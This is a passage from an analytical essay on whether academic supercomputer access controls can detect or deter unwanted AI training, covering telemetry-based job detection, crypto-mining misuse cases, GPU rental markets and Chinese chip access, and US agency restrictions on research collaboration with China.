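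However, Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated power data, and they acknowledge that other work whose power use has a similar rhythm would also trigger it. In their simulation, one main job used 90% of the data centre's computing power. On the Princeton cluster, 95% of jobs requested a single GPU, so a meter for the whole building would pick up many unrelated jobs at once. The method might work better on a run like Apertus, but CSCS could notice that run without a power meter.

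### What the readings can't separate

Training neural networks is now an ordinary part of research, so an operator who detects training would also like to know whether the project is pretraining a model from scratch or fine-tuning one that it downloaded. The two are hard to tell apart in the readings because fine-tuning has the same basic steps as other training, as *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) explains. That dataset uses fine-tuning to represent training in general. Gargiulo and Kulp's "training" class includes both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains a small set of added parameters. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulations that training repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second and fine-tuning 0.3 to 0.7 times, so the two ranges overlap.

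The amount of compute a job uses can help an operator identify it, since pretraining a large model usually takes much more than training an existing model further. But the additional training for the larger Apertus 1.5 model took about as much compute as pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would.

A dangerous model can be even harder to distinguish from a harmless one of equal size. Suppose two biology groups train models of the same design, one on harmless proteins and the other on proteins from dangerous pathogens. Both jobs do the same kinds of calculation on different numbers, and they use almost the same amount of time, memory and power. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because these measurements contain almost no information about what the data represent. To tell the jobs apart, someone has to read the proposal and ask the principal investigator about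 it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance as models gain more from compute used during inference and fine-tuning becomes more powerful. A detector built to flag training would miss a large inference job, whatever the model was doing.

### Twenty jobs in a million

Suppose someone nevertheless built a detector that caught 95% of the jobs that ought to worry an operator and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest. A large national machine can run nearly a million jobs a year. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers 75,703 jobs in a single month on Perlmutter, a US Department of Energy supercomputer in California. If 20 jobs in a million were of concern, the results would look like this:

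| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,980 |

Only about one flag in 530 would be correct. Checking every flag for 15 minutes would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A reviewer who had already dismissed several hundred false alarms might well dismiss a real one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000 for even half the flags to be correct. The detectors described above have the easier task of detecting training in general, so even a perfect one would flag every student who was legitimately training a model.

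Large allocations are much easier to review. If each of a year's two Maximize rounds supported 90 projects, the total would be 180, and the Energy Department's INCITE programme supported another 75 for 2026. At two hours each, reviewing these 255 projects would take about 500 hours. Reviewers could read each proposal, compare it with the GPU-hours and software in the logs, and call the PI if something didn't fit. They could ignore small projects with little loss, because the upper bound already rules out near-frontier training there.

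This does almost nothing to keep named foreign institutions off the machines, which still depends on the identity checks described earlier.

### Insiders who mined cryptocurrency

Some people use academic machines for purposes they know the operator would refuse. The best-documented cases involve cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns digital coins by doing large numbers of calculations. The *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014), from the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes a researcher who mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. He used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He claimed to be testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. The inspector general learned of the case from reports about his activity. He lost access to all NSF-funded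 supercomputers, and the NSF suspended him from dealings with the whole federal government.

Harvard had a similar case in February 2014. Someone in the university community had set up an operation on the Odyssey cluster to mine another currency, dogecoin. An assistant dean wrote in an internal email that it was "consuming significant resources", according to Nextgov's *Harvard supercomputer exploited to mine Dogecoin* (2014), and the person lost access to the university's research computing. CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers* reported that a contractor also mined about $7,000 in cryptocurrency on supercomputers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and avoided prison.

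Clemson University in South Carolina shows more clearly how monitoring can help. Staff noticed that some nodes on the Palmetto cluster were running at full capacity when nobody was supposed to be using them. Software that combined server and network logs then pointed to cryptocurrency mining under a student's account. EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer* reports that the student had been hacked, so the culprit seems to have been an outsider. The staff had an unusually easy clue because the nodes should have been idle. A security researcher told EdScoop that heavy use might look very normal on a supercomputer that people expect to be busy.

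These cases show that a genuine account and a plausible research role don't guarantee honest use. The bitcoin case shows that misuse can become expensive before anyone stops it. However, the cases involved mining rather than AI training, and they can't show how often misuse goes unnoticed, since only the discovered ones became public.

Billing can give someone outside the computing centre a reason to check how its machines are being used, since a principal investigator (PI) who never looks at a usage dashboard will probably still notice an unexpected bill. The University of Maine System's *HPC Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans cryptocurrency mining by name and charges PIs for the GPU-hours their users reserve.

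### Privacy, staff time and several sites

Researchers may object that monitoring exposes unpublished work. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it doesn't read code, training data or model weights. That is a real advantage, but the SuperCloud classifier could often identify the type of network someone was training from the readings alone, and this might be useful to a rival group before the work is published. The SuperCloud team anonymised its logs before releasing them, and the Perlmutter data can't be shared publicly.

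The objection is weaker when only the cluster's own staff see the logs. The University of Arizona's *Acceptable Use* warns users that its analysts, some of them foreign nationals, have full access to all files and data on the system, and the university prohibits users from storing medical or export-controlled data there. An analyst who can already open a user's program learns little more from its power consumption. Researchers have better reason to worry about who else receives the logs and how long anyone keeps them.

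An outside regulator might be able to verify facts about a particular job without seeing the user's code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses doing this with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. For a university reviewing its own projects, talking to the principal investigator is much simpler.

Staff time is a more practical constraint. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) found that some computing centres automatically notified users about faulty jobs, but staff at many others still searched job data for them by hand. A centre that relies on manual checks couldn't handle 10,000 alarms a year, but its staff could sort projects by GPU-hours and look at the largest.

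Much of this monitoring also helps operators find wasted capacity. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university-managed cluster with 219 GPUs where average utilisation over a week was only 19.8%, even though jobs were waiting in the queue. Its designers used readings from individual GPUs, jobs and users to look for the wasted capacity. A reviewer could use the same data to look for unexplained training, so the university wouldn't have to pay for a separate monitoring system.

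When a project uses several sites, each operator's logs show only part of its computing. ACCESS can add up only the hours that it awards. Centres could close much of this gap by sharing each project's total GPU-hours and the type of chip. That is enough to calculate the upper bound, and it reveals far less about unpublished research than second-by-second readings. The total would still leave out any computing rented from a commercial cloud.

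## Would people who are shut out be stopped?

A research group that loses its account on an academic supercomputer can often buy the same computing elsewhere, and replacing even a large academic award would cost only about $130,000. A group without that money can start from a model someone else has trained, or wait for training to become cheaper. Exclusion therefore most hurts people with little money and few connections, who are unlikely to train a near-frontier model. Preventing military simulation may be a better reason to refuse some institutions, although one of the most prominent builds supercomputers itself.

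### What the same hours cost to rent

In late November 2026 an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which describes an index that combines cloud prices with surveys of contracts, lists a price of $2.82. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that transaction price and a median advertised price of $3.53. The costs below use $2.95, so they could be off by about a fifth, and they treat every academic GPU-hour as an H100-hour.

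| Amount of computing | H100-hours | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs for a year | 35,000 | $103,000 |
| Average ACCESS Maximize award | 44,000 | $130,000 |
| Average INCITE award, if on Frontier | 1 million | $3 million |
| Main training run for the larger Apertus model | 6 million | $18 million |
| 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 7 million | $21 million |
| Grok 4 estimate at 40% utilisation | 350 million | $1 billion |

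Many academics couldn't pay for even the computing in the table's first row, since about 85% of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey described earlier had no cloud budget. A defence university or a technology company could easily pay for the first two rows. Anyone who can spend $21 million on a training run has little reason to disguise it as climate research on a campus cluster. A cloud company would notice a customer renting more than 3,000 H100s for three months, but it would also have a financial reason to accept them.

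American cloud companies can accept many customers whom ACCESS has to refuse, because the NSF's ban applies to the centres it funds and selling computing time generally doesn't count as an export. In August 2024, Reuters reported from Chinese tender documents that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account, through an intermediary, to use A100 and H100 chips. At the November 2026 price, that would pay for the use of one H100 for 13 months.

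People who can pay for chips can't always get them. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and *The Great GPU Shortage*, also from SemiAnalysis, reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. Newer chips became even scarcer, and by November an H200 cost $6.88 an hour and a B200, from the Blackwell generation, cost $9.52. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relayed an investment firm's estimate that H200 rents had risen 160% since January, compared with 35% for the H100. Even so, renting an H100 costs less than half of what it did in late 2023, when the SemiAnalysis index stood at $6.62 an hour.

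The world's supply of AI compute is also very large compared with any academic machine. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, or 12 million if installation took longer than assumed. The five best-supplied frontier developers probably used less than half. Isambard-AI, Alps, JUPITER, Frontier and El Capitan together have the equivalent of about 99,000 H100s, less than 1% of either estimate. Much of the rest isn't for rent, because companies use it for their own products, but a user denied access to all five machines could still try nearly the whole market.

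### Megaspeed and the market in South-East Asia

Chinese companies have rented computing on a much larger scale from data centres in third countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, is the best-documented supplier. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 136,000 units, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath. More than half were Blackwells. Counting exactly half as Blackwells, at 2.5 H100s each, and the rest as one H100 each gives a total of about 240,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Colossus had in March 2025 and 22 times the size of Alps.

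Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and put their value at 13.3 billion US dollars (republished by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this sum includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it overstates the real business.

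The individual entries are more useful. In one, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,362 H100 servers for $578 million. With the usual eight chips in each, that would be about 18,900 H100s, or about 590 times the rough figure of 32 GPUs for the eight people whom ACCESS removed in 2025. Another entry records a $1.1 billion agreement to supply 44,820 additional petaflops to Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. That equals about 45,000 H100s, or four times Alps, if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and about half as many if it refers to 8-bit.

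Reuters couldn't establish which deals went through, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary export licences. The records don't show hardware reaching China, and Megaspeed says it complied with the law. When Megaspeed signed these contracts, the United States generally allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese customers for use outside China. The contracts are therefore good evidence of how much computing Chinese companies wanted abroad, but they don't establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

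The evidence of smuggling comes from elsewhere and is thinner. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* relayed Bloomberg's finding of a gap between the hardware Megaspeed imported and its declared data-centre capacity. In November 2026, Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. According to EconoTimes, filings mention one rack and a separate server there, a tiny amount compared with the contracts.

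Enforcement took years. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June 2025, NPR reported. But the Malaysian subsidiary's largest listed hardware order, $804 million for 249 Blackwell systems from the Californian server maker Aivres, is dated July 2025. If Aivres delivered the systems, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not keep its chips from Megaspeed. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

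The November 2026 rule on remote access has since made this route harder. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Nvidia expects other customers to make up the difference, but the forecast gives a rough idea of how much hardware the rules could affect. By comparison, renting all the GPU time in the September 2024 Maximize round would cost about $12 million.

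The rule is much less of an obstacle to a professor in Beijing who wants to rent five GPUs in Malaysia, because five would use very little of the data centre's limit of about 760 H100s.

### Chips inside China

Some American chips reach China legally. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same peak speed, so each company had gained nearly as much computing power as Alps. The named buyers are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so a university would probably have to rent the chips from one of them.

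Another 600,000 or so H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The United States had also set limits, including a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity that American customers received, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains. But the Chinese government held up these chips to make companies use domestic ones. The chips in Hong Kong have about six times the combined computing power of the five public machines mentioned above. A few GPUs at an American university could make a difference to one research group, but they are unlikely to make much difference to China's overall AI development when its government is leaving that many chips in storage.

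Chinese chips are a real but imperfect substitute. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips at 30% utilisation, close to the 32% that the Swiss team achieved on Alps, although Huawei was describing its own product. Chinese companies have still committed billions of dollars to Nvidia hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia, which they presumably wouldn't have done if they could get enough equally good chips at home.

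A university can also rent Nvidia chips inside China. In October 2026 a provider in eastern China was offering 128 H100 units on a five-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The asking price was about 14.58 yuan, or roughly $2, per GPU-hour, and no customer had yet completed the deal. The monthly and hourly prices imply that each unit has eight GPUs, for a total of about 1,000.

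Some listed universities have bought their own AI chips. Reuters found tender documents in January 2024 showing that the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, had bought six Nvidia A100s in May 2023, after the United States restricted their export. Tsinghua University, which isn't one of the Seven Sons, had bought about 80 since the restrictions began. These purchases are small, but most allocations on academic supercomputers are small too.

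A listed university could therefore replace a typical ACCESS allocation in several ways. None is free, and some break American law, but all have been used at that scale or larger.

### Getting by with less hardware

A group can also reduce the computing it needs, most simply by downloading an open-weight model. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A Chinese university doesn't need an American account to get open models, and some of the best known, such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, come from Chinese companies.

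The gap in practical ability may be longer than four months, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. It would also grow if companies stopped releasing their best weights. Anyone who downloads one of the largest open models also needs a full eight-GPU server or more to run it. Still, even a one-year gap would be much shorter than the time a university would need to train a comparable model from scratch on its own hardware.

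A university can then fine-tune the model. One form of fine-tuning is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models it had trained this way on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its much larger R1 model.

The hardware for that last step is modest. Suppose the examples average 5,000 tokens each and the smaller model has 8 billion parameters. One pass through the examples takes

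6 × 8 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.9×10^20 FLOP

which four H100s at 40% utilisation can do in about a day and a half. This leaves out the cost of running the large model to write the examples, and the result is weaker than the model it learned from. But a group with four GPUs could never have trained either model from the beginning.

Cluster operators have little power over distillation. A company that sells access to a closed model can close the accounts of people who collect its outputs for training. But when the stronger model is open, a group can run it on any suitable hardware, and nobody can cut off the group's access.

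Training from scratch also requires less compute over time, as researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data. The rate is disputed. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold reduction each year. A later estimate is about sixfold a year, and another is between 16-fold and 60-fold.

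Part of this disagreement seems to be about what to count. An estimate meant to isolate the effect of better algorithms will be lower than an estimate of how cheaply a developer can match something another developer has already done. The developer catching up may have better data, may have learned from the first model's outputs, and knows that the result is possible. The second kind of estimate is more relevant to an excluded group, which would mostly be trying to catch up. But the highest figures come from a period of unusually fast change and may not last.

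Training spread over many small sites would also weaken any rule that depends on the size of a single site.

### How long a refusal delays someone

These estimates give a rough way to calculate how much time a refusal buys. Suppose a group wants to reproduce a particular model, and training that model takes N FLOP today. Better methods reduce this requirement r-fold each year, so after t years it is N/r^t. The group can start once the requirement has fallen to the amount of compute it has, A:

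N/r^t = A, so t = ln(N/A) / ln r

Now suppose that access controls cut the group's compute by a factor of k, to A/k. The waiting time becomes ln(kN/A) / ln r. Subtracting the first from the second gives the delay:

delay = ln k / ln r years

N and A both drop out, so the delay doesn't depend on how large the model is, as long as the group couldn't already train it.

| Cut in compute | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 16 | r = 60 |
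|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (k = 2) | 0.6 years | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tenfold (k = 10) | 2.1 years | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hundredfold (k = 100) | 4.2 years | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in compute, so cutting a group's compute a hundredfold delays it only twice as long as cutting it tenfold.

The formula assumes that the group's compute stays fixed after the cut. If it doubled every year, through purchases or rentals, the delay from a tenfold cut at r = 3 would fall from 2.1 years to 1.3. The formula also assumes that r is constant and that the group can use every improvement as soon as it appears. That could make the estimates too short, because some improvements depend on methods that companies keep secret and others help large training runs more than small ones.

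The formula also leaves out progress at the frontier. At the 4.2-fold annual growth mentioned earlier, the largest training runs would become about 20 times larger during a 2.1-year delay, so by the time the group could match the old model, it would be far behind the new ones. But a group with fixed compute would fall behind them even if it kept its academic account.

k is probably much closer to one than to ten, because an academic allocation is often only part of a group's computing. A group with 20 GPUs of its own and five through ACCESS would go from 25 to 20 if it lost the account, so k would be 1.25. The delay would be about two and a half months at r = 3 and about three weeks at r = 60. k would reach ten only if the academic machine supplied 90% of the group's computing and the group found no replacement.

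### Who might still be stopped

Some people depend heavily on a single supercomputer. A doctoral student at a listed university may have no budget, no influence over her university's purchases and no way to pay a foreign cloud company. Free access to a well-run supercomputer is worth more to her than the rental price suggests, because it comes with working software and staff who can fix problems. In a country under comprehensive US sanctions, even a well-funded professor may have few legal sources of advanced chips.

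Exclusion does have an effect, because not everyone can go elsewhere. People with the fewest alternatives may lose most of their computing. But they are also likely to be doing the smallest projects, so exclusion affects their careers much more than it affects frontier AI. Sanctions law already excludes many of those in the most isolated countries.

A supporter of access controls could reply that no single control has to stop anyone, because each one makes the others more effective. The formula shows that this is right in principle. Imagine a group with five GPUs of its own, 20 rented abroad and five through ACCESS. Closing only the ACCESS account cuts its total from 30 GPUs to 25 and delays it by about two months at r = 3. If it has already lost the rented GPUs, closing that account cuts its total from ten to five and delays it by nearly eight months.

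There are signs that controls on commercial computing can affect larger developers. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that US limits on computing could delay GLM-5.5, a model expected from the Chinese company Z.AI, until 2027. That was only a forecast, and the rule was less than two weeks old. Few commercial controls yet affect users as small as an academic group, though. The rule on overseas data centres doesn't normally prevent a Chinese university from renting 20 GPUs, and no comparable rule covers American cloud companies' data centres in the US. Until that changes, closing academic accounts mostly moves small users to a paid service.

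Military simulation may be a stronger reason to refuse some institutions access. Engineers use supercomputers to model the airflow around a missile or the behaviour of an explosive, and this work needs the 64-bit arithmetic that academic machines have traditionally provided. A small allocation can be enough for a useful result, even though it is a minute fraction of what Grok 4 needed. The estimates of falling compute needs describe language models, so a group that lost its machine couldn't count on its simulations needing a third as much computing a year later.

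Concern about military use of supercomputers is older than concern about frontier AI. In 2015 the US Commerce Department put the National University of Defense Technology and three Chinese national supercomputing centres on the Entity List because it believed their machines were being used in work on nuclear explosives. In 2021 it added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations over their links to the military.

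The newest rental chips are also less suited to simulation work, because Nvidia has designed them mainly for low-precision AI calculations. Its B300 is many times slower than an H100 at 64-bit arithmetic. Simulation groups could still rent older GPUs or ordinary processors, which their software was often written for.

However, the institutions that cause the most concern may need American machines the least. The National University of Defense Technology, which Moolenaar named in his letter, designed Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2015 by the Top500 ranking. A weapons laboratory would have good reason not to put secret programs on a computer where American staff can read the files. The more plausible risk is unclassified work at a university with military ties, such as a study of hypersonic airflow that uses published software. Denying access to a researcher doing that work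 would help only if her own university couldn't provide the few nodes she needs, and American officials may know little about how much computing the university has to spare.

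## What do access controls cost open research?

On 5 September 2025, NASA stopped Chinese citizens from using its supercomputers. Nobody seems to have published a measure of how much this harmed its research, or how much the newer restrictions at the NSF have harmed research there. But researchers have measured losses after earlier federal investigations of scientists with ties to China, and some of those losses probably came from people giving up work that was still allowed. The harm from an access control may therefore depend less on how many accounts it closes than on how other researchers react.

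### NASA's exclusion of Chinese citizens

Freedman and Wattles reported for CNN, in *Trump admin escalates space race with China*, that under a NASA policy, Chinese researchers with US visas could no longer enter the agency's sites, use its supercomputers or join video calls with NASA colleagues. These researchers also couldn't attend NASA-funded meetings, even online.

Two people at NASA told CNN anonymously that the change affected hundreds of scientists, but a NASA spokesperson put the number at fewer than 100. NASA funded many of the researchers in the larger count, so the smaller count may leave out people at universities, though that is a guess.

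The two sources said that the exclusion was disrupting NASA's work and could hold back the careers of younger Chinese researchers. Climate scientists stood to be affected most, because they run their models on supercomputers. The sources were well placed to see the disruption, but CNN's report contains no count of cancelled projects or delayed papers. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because at least 4,000 NASA employees were taking offers to resign at the time and the president's proposed budget for 2026 would have cut the agency's science funding by nearly half.

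NASA said it was protecting its facilities, materials and network, but didn't cite a particular incident. When CNN asked for the reasons, NASA's press office sent a clip of the acting administrator talking about the race to the moon with China.

The Wolf Amendment of 2011 already barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special permission. That law covers dealings with China's government and companies, whereas the 2025 policy excluded people based on their citizenship, including those who worked for American universities. Like other citizenship rules, the policy was therefore a poor way to deny computing power to a particular Chinese institution.

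### The NSF's ban on working with restricted entities

The NSF's newer policy depends instead on who employs a researcher. In a letter to researchers of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the agency announced that it would bar the use of its money for research with organisations on US government restricted-party lists, or with their employees. The senior people on an NSF grant would also have to give up any position at a listed organisation and any research support from one. They and their universities would have to certify this when they applied.

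The NSF's new ban would go further than ACCESS's rule against users associated with restricted entities, because it isn't limited to computing. Suppose the chemist in the earlier example has an NSF grant and a co-author at Beihang University, a listed institution. The co-author has no American account and contributes only ideas and edits to drafts. ACCESS's rule doesn't affect him, but the ban would stop her from working with him on the funded project.

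It would also partly close the gap in ACCESS's checks for professors with two employers. A professor with a second post at a listed university would have to give it up before taking a senior role on an NSF grant. But an ordinary user added to an allocation by someone else might not have to sign anything.

The NSF plans to bar partners named on 12 government lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, compared with the four lists it gave its supercomputing centres in 2025. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) relayed a report in the journal Science that the ban would cover "nearly all Chinese research institutions". But the Taiwanese news site UDN's *美國家科學基金新規 可能大範圍衝擊中美學術合作* reported that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities, which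 are among China's strongest, were not on the lists, so "nearly all" understates how much collaboration could continue.

The meaning of "collaboration" is also unclear. The law firm Steptoe (2026) noted that the NSF had not defined the term, and advised universities to consider whether joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and multi-institution projects count. A university that certifies falsely can be liable under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Recklessness is enough for liability, so a university can't protect itself by declining to check whether its certification is true.

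### The White House proposal

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already proposed a broader rule. Its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), published on 29 May, would rewrite the rules for grants across the government. Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026) quotes a section that would prohibit spending federal money on a "collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. The rule would therefore cover whole countries, so a Chinese university could be off limits without being on any list.

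The law firm Schwabe's *New Grant Regulations from OMB* compares the proposed restriction on federal funding to extending the Wolf Amendment to the whole government. Exceptions would need either a law expressly authorising the work or approval from the agency head, after senior officials had decided that the work posed no national security risk. Researchers could still use non-federal money.

That last freedom might be more limited on a shared cluster. According to Schwabe, the prohibition also covers indirect costs, the overheads that universities charge to grants. Universities can use that money to help pay for shared computers. A joint project with Tsinghua could therefore be a problem if it ran on the campus cluster, even if a private foundation paid for the research. OMB would probably have to clarify how far the prohibition extends.

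According to *美NSF新規「中國科學家幾全面禁止合作」 美學界批：百害無一利*, an article in the US Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, the NSF's ban would stop American grant holders from working with Omar Yaghi, a Nobel prize-winning chemist whom Tsinghua recently recruited from Berkeley. But the article also includes Tsinghua among the unlisted universities. If that is right, the NSF's ban would allow the collaboration, and OMB's country rule would be the obstacle.

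### What is in force

Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming* explains that a temporary spending law signed on 2 September stops OMB from putting its proposed rule, or a substantially similar one, into effect. The block lasts through 11 December 2026, and Congress could renew it. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, insists that any final spending deal block the rule.

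It is less clear whether the NSF's ban is in force. The agency planned to start it in the fiscal year that began on 1 October, when its new grant guidance took effect, but the date alone didn't bring the ban into force. EDGI, a group that tracks US environmental policy, listed the ban among the changes in the draft guidance. The American Institute of Biological Sciences later reported in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that the NSF had removed the provisions that "rested solely on OMB's proposal". The ban may have survived, because the NSF had its own reasons for it and had modelled it on the Defense Department's policy. This is an inference from the draft, so a university would need the final guidance before relying on it.

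| Policy | Whom it excludes | From what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's exclusion | Chinese citizens with US visas | NASA sites, meetings, network and supercomputers | Began on 5 September 2025 |
| NSF's instruction to centres | People associated with entities on four lists | Machines that the NSF funded | Began on 30 September 2025 |
| NSF's collaboration ban | Entities on 12 lists, and their employees | NSF-funded research | Announced; unclear whether the final guidance includes it |
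| OMB's proposal | Covered foreign countries and entities | Federally funded collaboration | Not in force; Congress has blocked it through 11 December |

More than 100 organisations complained to Congress in November that agencies were bypassing the block by copying parts of OMB's proposal into their own policies. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that the letter named the NSF, NASA and the Department of Energy, all of which own or fund research supercomputers.

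### The arguments over the bans

The NSF argues that the government has already decided these organisations are dangerous enough to restrict, so the agency no longer thinks it can make joint projects safe by managing the risks. It would be odd for the Commerce Department to restrict exports to a laboratory while the NSF paid Americans to do research with it. The NSF also hopes that matching the Defense Department's approach will reduce paperwork.

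This reasoning works better for some lists than for others. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) warns its researchers that the government created the lists under different laws and for different purposes. The Federal Communications Commission's list, for example, covers risky telecommunications equipment and services. A company's presence on that list might be a good reason not to buy its routers, but it is weaker evidence that writing a paper with one of its mathematicians would endanger national security.

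World Journal relayed reactions from Science. John Moolenaar, who had led the complaints about ACCESS, praised the NSF and urged other agencies to follow. Peter Michelson, a physicist at Stanford, thought that the NSF's policy and OMB's rule would damage American science. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese science policy, feared that politicians would add more and more researchers to the banned lists. His worry is about the next version of the policy. Any list can grow, as a supporter could point out, but when a list serves 12 purposes at once, officials who add a company for one reason may not notice that they have also ended a research project.

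Neely (2026), in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*, reports that the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB) supported stronger research security as a goal but thought several provisions in the NSF's draft could work against the draft's own aims. OMB's proposal drew at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical. The total doesn't measure opposition to the China provisions, because the proposal would also give political appointees more power over grants.

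### Losses that researchers have measured

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2021*, using data from the Computing Research Association, found that international students earned 64% of new AI doctorates in North America in 2019. About 82% of the foreign graduates stayed in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) found that, in a sample of leading AI researchers at American institutions, 38% had done their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A badly designed rule could therefore affect many researchers, though these figures aren't evidence that any rule has driven people away.

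The best evidence on this question comes from an earlier crackdown. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking universities about scientists who might have hidden foreign ties. That year the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran until 2022 and also led to prosecutions of academics.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially in measures that account for the papers' impact. This comparison removes the effects of anything that hurt all international research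 equally, but it can't fully remove the effects of the pandemic, which cut travel to China for longer than travel to most places. The study covers medicine and the life sciences, where researchers may need visits and biological samples that computer scientists don't.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, tracked scientists' institutional addresses across a large database of papers and found that more scientists of Chinese origin were leaving the United States for China. They also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. About 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had previously won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. The address data record actual moves, but some scientists may have moved for better jobs in China rather than out of fear. The survey measures fear more directly, but thinking about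 leaving isn't the same as going, and the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond.

The China Initiative damaged research in both countries. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found that the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers with earlier American collaborators fell after the initiative began. A supporter of restrictions could reasonably count this as a success, at least in fields with military uses, though an epidemiologist probably wouldn't.

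All of these studies measured the effects of investigations that could end a career. Losing a supercomputer account is much less frightening, so their results don't apply directly to access controls. Still, far more scientists changed their behaviour than the NIH questioned. A supercomputing centre that removes eight people could have a similar indirect effect if hundreds of others conclude that a Chinese name on a project will cause trouble, though this is only a prediction so far.

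### Paperwork

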